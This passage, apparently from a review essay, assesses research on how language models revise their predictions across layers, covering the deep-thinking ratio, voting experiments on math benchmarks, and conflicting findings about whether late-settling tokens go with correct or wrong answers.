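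These correlations sound stronger than they are because they compare group averages, not individual solutions. The researchers sorted the solutions by ratio into five equal groups, computed each group's accuracy, and correlated the five averages. Suppose the accuracies are 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, and the ratio rises evenly from group to group. The correlation over the five groups is then 1, but the correlation between a solution's group and whether that solution is correct is only about 0.06, so the ratio would hardly help to judge a single solution.

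With only five points, chance can produce a high correlation. As a rough guide, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test, and 12 of the 32 do. It is more convincing that 30 of the 32 are positive, although many of these settings share questions or use closely related models.

The ratio's lead over simpler measures is modest. The best measure of the model's final confidence had an average correlation of 0.605, and preferring shorter solutions gave 0.594. Length also complicates the interpretation. In the paper's worked example, a wrong solution has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while a correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. Despite its lower ratio, the wrong solution therefore contains far more late-settling tokens, about 3,850 compared with about 710.

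Easier questions could explain part of the correlation if they lead to both short solutions and a high ratio. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing solutions to the same question. The researchers started 48 solutions, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a vote over their answers. Across two models and four benchmarks, this matched a vote over all 48 or beat it by up to 3.4 points, with about half the computation. Selecting by the ratio also beat selecting by confidence in seven of the eight cases.

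The gains are small for these benchmarks, since one extra correct answer on the 30 AIME problems adds 3.3 points. The paper reports two figures, 92.7% and 90.0%, for what seems to be the same vote of all 48 solutions on AIME 2025. It doesn't include a vote of 24 solutions chosen at random, which would also halve the compute and show how much the ratio contributes.

It is surprising that 50 tokens are enough, because the correct solution in the paper's example is still restating the problem at that point. The ratio can't yet reflect effort on the difficult steps, and it may partly measure what kind of text the model writes. In another of the paper's examples, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle late. A solution that starts calculating sooner would then have a higher ratio than one that rambles, even if equivalent tokens settle at the same depth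 in both. Computing the ratio separately for numbers and ordinary words would test this.

### Why the signs differ

The studies differ in what they measure and where they measure it.

| Study | Where | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | One label after false examples | Accuracy at each layer | Late changes lower accuracy |
| Xie and colleagues | One answer token after written reasoning | Agreement with the final layer | Less agreement on wrong answers |
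| Yang and colleagues | Prepared answers to questions | Entropy at each layer | Different pattern for wrong answers |
| Chen and colleagues | All tokens of a long solution | Share of tokens that settle late | More late settling in correct solutions |
| *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* | Next tokens in ordinary text | Share of early guesses that change | Most change |

The results of Xie and colleagues and Chen and colleagues may be compatible, although they look contradictory because a token that settles late usually has low agreement between layers. Xie and colleagues' result is about a single answer token, while Chen and colleagues' is about the thousands of tokens leading up to it. A number may settle late when the model first calculates it and early when the model repeats it, as the answer "13" does in an example from Chen and colleagues. A good solution could therefore contain many late-settling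 steps and end in an answer on which the layers agree.

A simple check would be to measure settling depth only at the final answer token. If late settling there correlated with errors, the choice of tokens would explain the conflict. If it still correlated with correct answers, differences in the models or tasks would have to explain it.

How much the later layers help depends on the task. In simple classification, a model may have enough information to answer well halfway through, and false examples can then lead the later layers to make the answer worse. A calculation may need every layer, so stopping early would lose the result. Naming an object in a caption can resemble either case, because the object may be obvious by the middle layers or the model may need the later ones to tell a bowl from a hat.

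Even within one study, the relationship between revision and accuracy can reverse depending on what is compared. Xie and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered agreement between layers while raising accuracy, but among answers with written reasoning, higher agreement went with higher accuracy. In GPT-OSS-120B, the deep-thinking ratio was also lower at higher-effort settings, which were more accurate. Comparing the amount of revision between two models or two prompts therefore doesn't show which is more reliable.

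The single-token results are the closest match for object hallucination, because a model also has to choose an object's first token in one run. They mostly support a link between disagreement and error. But the tasks have two or a few fixed answers, while a caption can continue with any word. None of the measures in the table counts how many different words come up, so these studies provide no direct support for the variety of guesses, the part of the Overthinking Score that distinguishes it from entropy.

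### Which explanations have been tested

Only two of the explanations were tested by changing the model's internal states. Halawi and colleagues removed attention heads and showed that copying from the prompt causes part of the drop in accuracy after false examples. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested the idea that a model first gathers the permitted answers and then chooses between them. The researchers copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but when they did it in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". This result supports two stages of processing without relying on a lens, but it doesn't show that moving between candidates causes errors.

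Xie and colleagues explain disagreement differently. In the models they examined, the middle layers attend most to the question and the reasoning, while multilayer perceptrons in the later layers have the most influence on the output. The later layers may therefore fail to use what the middle layers computed. The researchers observed where different components are active but did not alter those components to see whether agreement or accuracy improved.

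The idea that late settling reflects useful effort has also not been tested causally. Selecting solutions by their ratio shows that the ratio can help predict success, but not that late revision produces it. One could test this by weakening the late updates, as DAMO does in vision-language models, but only at tokens that settle late. If the revision is useful, accuracy should fall more than after the same change at an equal number of tokens that settle early. Both groups should contain similar tokens, such as digits, because disturbing a digit in a calculation probably does more harm than disturbing "and".

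The common-cause explanation, that difficult items cause both more revision and more errors, has been only partly tested. The voting experiments rule out differences between questions as the source of their gains, but some lines of reasoning about the same question can still be harder to complete than others. A stricter test would keep the question and written reasoning fixed and change only the intermediate guesses at the answer token. True-or-false questions would suit this test because a researcher could push the middle layers towards "True" or "False" and check how often the final answer follows.
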